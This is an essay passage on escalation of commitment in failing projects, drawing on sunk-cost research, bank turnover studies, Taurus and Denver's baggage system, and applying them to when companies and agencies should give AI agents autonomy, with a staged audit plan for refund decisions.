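The psychologist Chip Heath argued in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) that people set mental budgets and tend to stop investing when they use them up. On this view, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track their spending. But a budget can also make them stop too soon, when a nearly finished system is still worth completing. A limit on an AI agent's error rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the company has spent.

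Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people respond to evidence that a project is failing. Three worked best: setting minimum targets and changing policy if the project missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. According to Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, telling people that they would be judged on the results of their first investment made them more committed to it. Rewarding a manager for making an AI agent autonomous may therefore make the manager slower to admit that the agent isn't ready.

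Who sets the target may matter. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. Committing in advance to a stopping rule helped when the rule was given to the executives, but not much when they wrote it themselves. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better than a given rule, while giving executives better information did little. None of the remedies completely removed the bias toward continuing.

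This partly conflicts with Simonson and Staw, who found that having people outline their own minimum targets helped. Perhaps the executives found it easier to reinterpret a rule they had written themselves. Until researchers resolve the disagreement, it seems safer to have someone outside the project set the limit, since this worked in the test with experienced managers.

Pala and colleagues found that a simple aid can reduce how much people invest in a failing strategy. They told students that a supermarket strategy the students had supported was failing and asked how much of €1 million they would now invest in it. Students without help invested an average of about €624,000. Those who received a diagram of the business's causes and effects invested €433,000, or 31% less. A plain list of the important factors worked about as well, with no significant difference from the diagram. The groups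 had only 31 to 47 students each, and even those with the diagram put a lot of money into the failing strategy.

### Does a new decision-maker help?

Evidence from banks supports replacing the person who made the original decision. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), the study of bad loans that Camerer and Weber discuss, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted write-offs of bad loans, but write-offs did not predict turnover. This makes it less likely that the banks were simply firing people over bad loans, although a board that wanted to write off bad loans might have chosen managers who would do so.

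India offers a better test, because chiefs of its government-controlled banks must retire at 60 regardless of the bank's performance. Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, studied 27 of these banks during the global financial crisis, when 11 changed chiefs because of the retirement rule. Regulators were letting banks ease the terms of troubled loans without reporting them as bad. Banks with new chiefs were 28.9% less likely to lend to weak borrowers in a given quarter, and 29.6% less likely to ease the terms of those borrowers' existing loans. Auditors later found that banks whose old chiefs had stayed were hiding more losses.

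Tantri's explanation is career incentives rather than sunk costs. An outgoing chief could keep reported profits high until retirement by postponing losses, but a new chief would still be in charge when the loans failed. New chiefs of banks that were short of capital also postponed losses, because admitting them could have threatened the bank's survival. This suggests that replacing the manager of a faulty AI system may achieve little if the successor's budget still depends on the promised savings.

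New managers can also be too harsh. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) found in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* that new CEOs set aside more money for future losses and cut lending, and that earlier attempts to disguise bad loans could not explain this. Someone who takes over an AI system might likewise restore human review that isn't worth its cost, to avoid blame for a predecessor's mistakes.

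The evidence from other settings is mixed. Dunegan and his coauthors tested separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation instead of a classroom, and found only conditional support for it. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) found that the original decision-maker can even be the better choice. When the researchers first presented a project as a real option, with later events that would show whether to continue, the people who had started it took bad news more seriously and escalated less.

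Appointing a new boss may not be enough to stop a failing project quickly. When Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in November 1989, he inherited Taurus, a computer system for settling share trades. He had doubts from the start, but colleagues told him to leave it alone, and he let it run for more than three years. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes how he ended it in March 1993, after the exchange had spent over £80 million and City firms an estimated £400 million.

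Rawlins refused a request for more staff and hired an outside firm, which reported that Taurus was "not designed, let alone built". Expecting the board to dismiss this as his loss of nerve, he also got the consultants who had been running the project to review it. Then he offered to take the blame and resigned. He says he was already planning to leave that year, so his approach may not appeal to an executive who wants to stay.

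### How Denver gave up on its baggage system

Denver's new airport was due to open in October 1993 with an automated baggage system serving all three concourses. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995), a chronology by US congressional auditors, shows that the city had plenty of warning. Two consultants doubted in 1990 that anyone could build such a system in time, and the city chose ordinary tugs and carts. It reversed that decision in July 1991, after baggage experts at two airlines said the automated system was feasible. Sunk costs can't explain the reversal, because the city had not started building the system.

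They might help explain what happened next. The city awarded a $195.6 million contract in May 1992, then postponed the airport's opening four times. In a 1994 test in front of reporters, the system left clothes and other belongings scattered under its tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb still insisted that the airport would not open until he had seen the system work.

By then the delay was costing the airport system $18 million to $19 million a month, according to GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994), while a conventional baggage system would cost an estimated $51 million. The conventional system would pay for itself if it let the airport open about three months sooner, regardless of what the city had already spent on the automated one. In May 1994 the city hired another consultant, who recommended building a conventional system and testing the automated one in smaller parts. The airport opened in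 February 1995 with tugs and carts on two concourses and a scaled-down automated system on the third. The city had cut the automated system's required speed from 65 bags a minute per line to 30.

Webb stayed in charge throughout, so Denver did not need a new decision-maker to change course. MIT Sloan Management Review argues that Webb could change course partly because he had ways to save face. City officials blamed the contractor and called the conventional system a temporary backup. An organisation that plans from the start to restore human review whenever errors exceed a limit could reverse course too, without anyone having to admit failure.

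Denver also never opened the airport with a baggage system that didn't work. Everyone could see the system's failures, whereas a false accusation of fraud is much easier to overlook. Webb said that opening the airport and then having to shut it would be worse than not opening. The city could be cautious about how much authority it gave the system even while it was spending too much on it.

It is hard to know how far these lessons apply elsewhere, because the researchers derived their account of de-escalation from Denver and then applied it to Taurus, and both projects eventually ended. They did not compare them with similar projects that continued, which might also have had outside auditors and alternatives. Outside advice also doesn't always work quickly. In January 1997 a consultant reported that California's child-support computer system could probably never be fixed, but the state took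 another ten months to cancel it. By then the $75.5 million contract had led to costs of up to $345 million.

### What do existing rules require?

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets government benefits. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, federal agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and provide human oversight. The 365-day deadline for agencies to document their compliance passed in April 2026.

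The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, also requires a plan to stop using any high-impact system that performs badly. If an agency can't reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system. A rule like this might have stopped Robodebt in early 2017, when the department paused the online system but then kept averaging people's incomes. However, agencies test their own systems and can waive the requirements, although they must report and publish their waivers. An agency that badly needs the savings could judge its own system too leniently.

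There is little independent evidence on compliance. The Department of Labor told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that it had no active high-risk systems that broke the rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told the same site that some of the riskiest federal tools lacked real oversight. Published error rates would help settle the matter, but an agency can say it has tested a system without revealing how often the system was wrong.

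The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and has applied to new federal AI solicitations since autumn 2025. It directs agencies to guard against lock-in, for example by ensuring they can move their data to another supplier. According to National Law Review, contracts must also let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance. The Post Office lacked such access when it accepted Horizon without seeing the code or the number of bugs. But access would not have helped the sub-postmasters unless the Post Office had used it before prosecuting them.

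Neither memorandum covers private companies, state agencies or national security systems, so neither would have applied to Michigan's MiDAS or to the Pentagon's classified use of Claude.

The European Union's Data Act gives private buyers some help with lock-in. Since 12 September 2025, customers of cloud services, which probably include many AI agents sold online, have had the right to switch supplier with at most two months' notice. The old supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the switch, though it can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed contract early. Some of the rules don't apply to largely custom-built services, so the buyer of a system like Horizon would benefit much less than the buyer of a standard product. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening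 the rules further for some custom-made services and smaller suppliers.

The Data Act lowers the cost of leaving but doesn't help a buyer find out whether the next system is reliable. The same problem arises when a supplier replaces the model inside an agent the buyer already uses, because the old model's error rate may no longer apply. IT leaders interviewed in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) recommend testing again. M-25-22 encourages federal agencies to make vendors correct changes in a model's performance, but most private buyers would need to negotiate this themselves. A useful contract would require the supplier to announce a new model in advance and keep the old one available until the buyer has tested the replacement.

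### Widening authority step by step

A buyer can apply the review-cost test separately to cheap and expensive mistakes, and first give an agent authority over cases where mistakes are cheap. Suppose, as before, that reviewing a refund costs $6 and reviewers catch 75% of errors. The last column shows how many consecutive audited cases the agent must get right for the company to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below break-even.

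| Loss per error | Break-even error rate | Correct cases needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8% | 36 |
| $500 | 1.6% | 186 |
| $2,000 | 0.4% | 748 |

The company could then proceed as follows:

1. Before the agent starts work, someone whose budget and bonus don't depend on it sorts the cases by how much an error would cost everyone affected, including customers. The same person sets the maximum error rate for each group.
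2. People review every case at first, while auditors carefully check a random sample to measure how often the agent is wrong. The company doesn't book any savings from removing reviewers yet.
3. If the agent passes its audit on the $100 cases, it can handle them alone. A larger sample makes the audit fairer to a good agent. For example, the company could allow up to three errors in 100 cases. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test about 86% of the time, compared with 48% if it had to get 36 cases right in a row. An agent at the break-even rate of 8% would pass only about 4% of the time.
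4. Auditors keep checking samples of 100 cases after the reviewers have moved to other work. If they find seven or more errors, human review returns automatically. This would happen in only about 0.4% of samples if the true error rate were still 2%, but in 96% of them if it had risen to 12%. The company must keep enough trained people to make the return possible.
5. The agent has to pass a separate audit before it gets authority over the $500 cases, because a good record on small refunds may not carry over to large ones.
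6. If the supplier changes the model, or the company gives the agent new tools or permissions, people review every case again until the agent has passed a new audit.

The agent may never be ready to handle some cases alone. A company with only 200 of the $2,000 cases a year would need almost four years to audit 748 of them, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. Reviewing all 200 costs $1,200 a year, so the company should keep reviewing them all.
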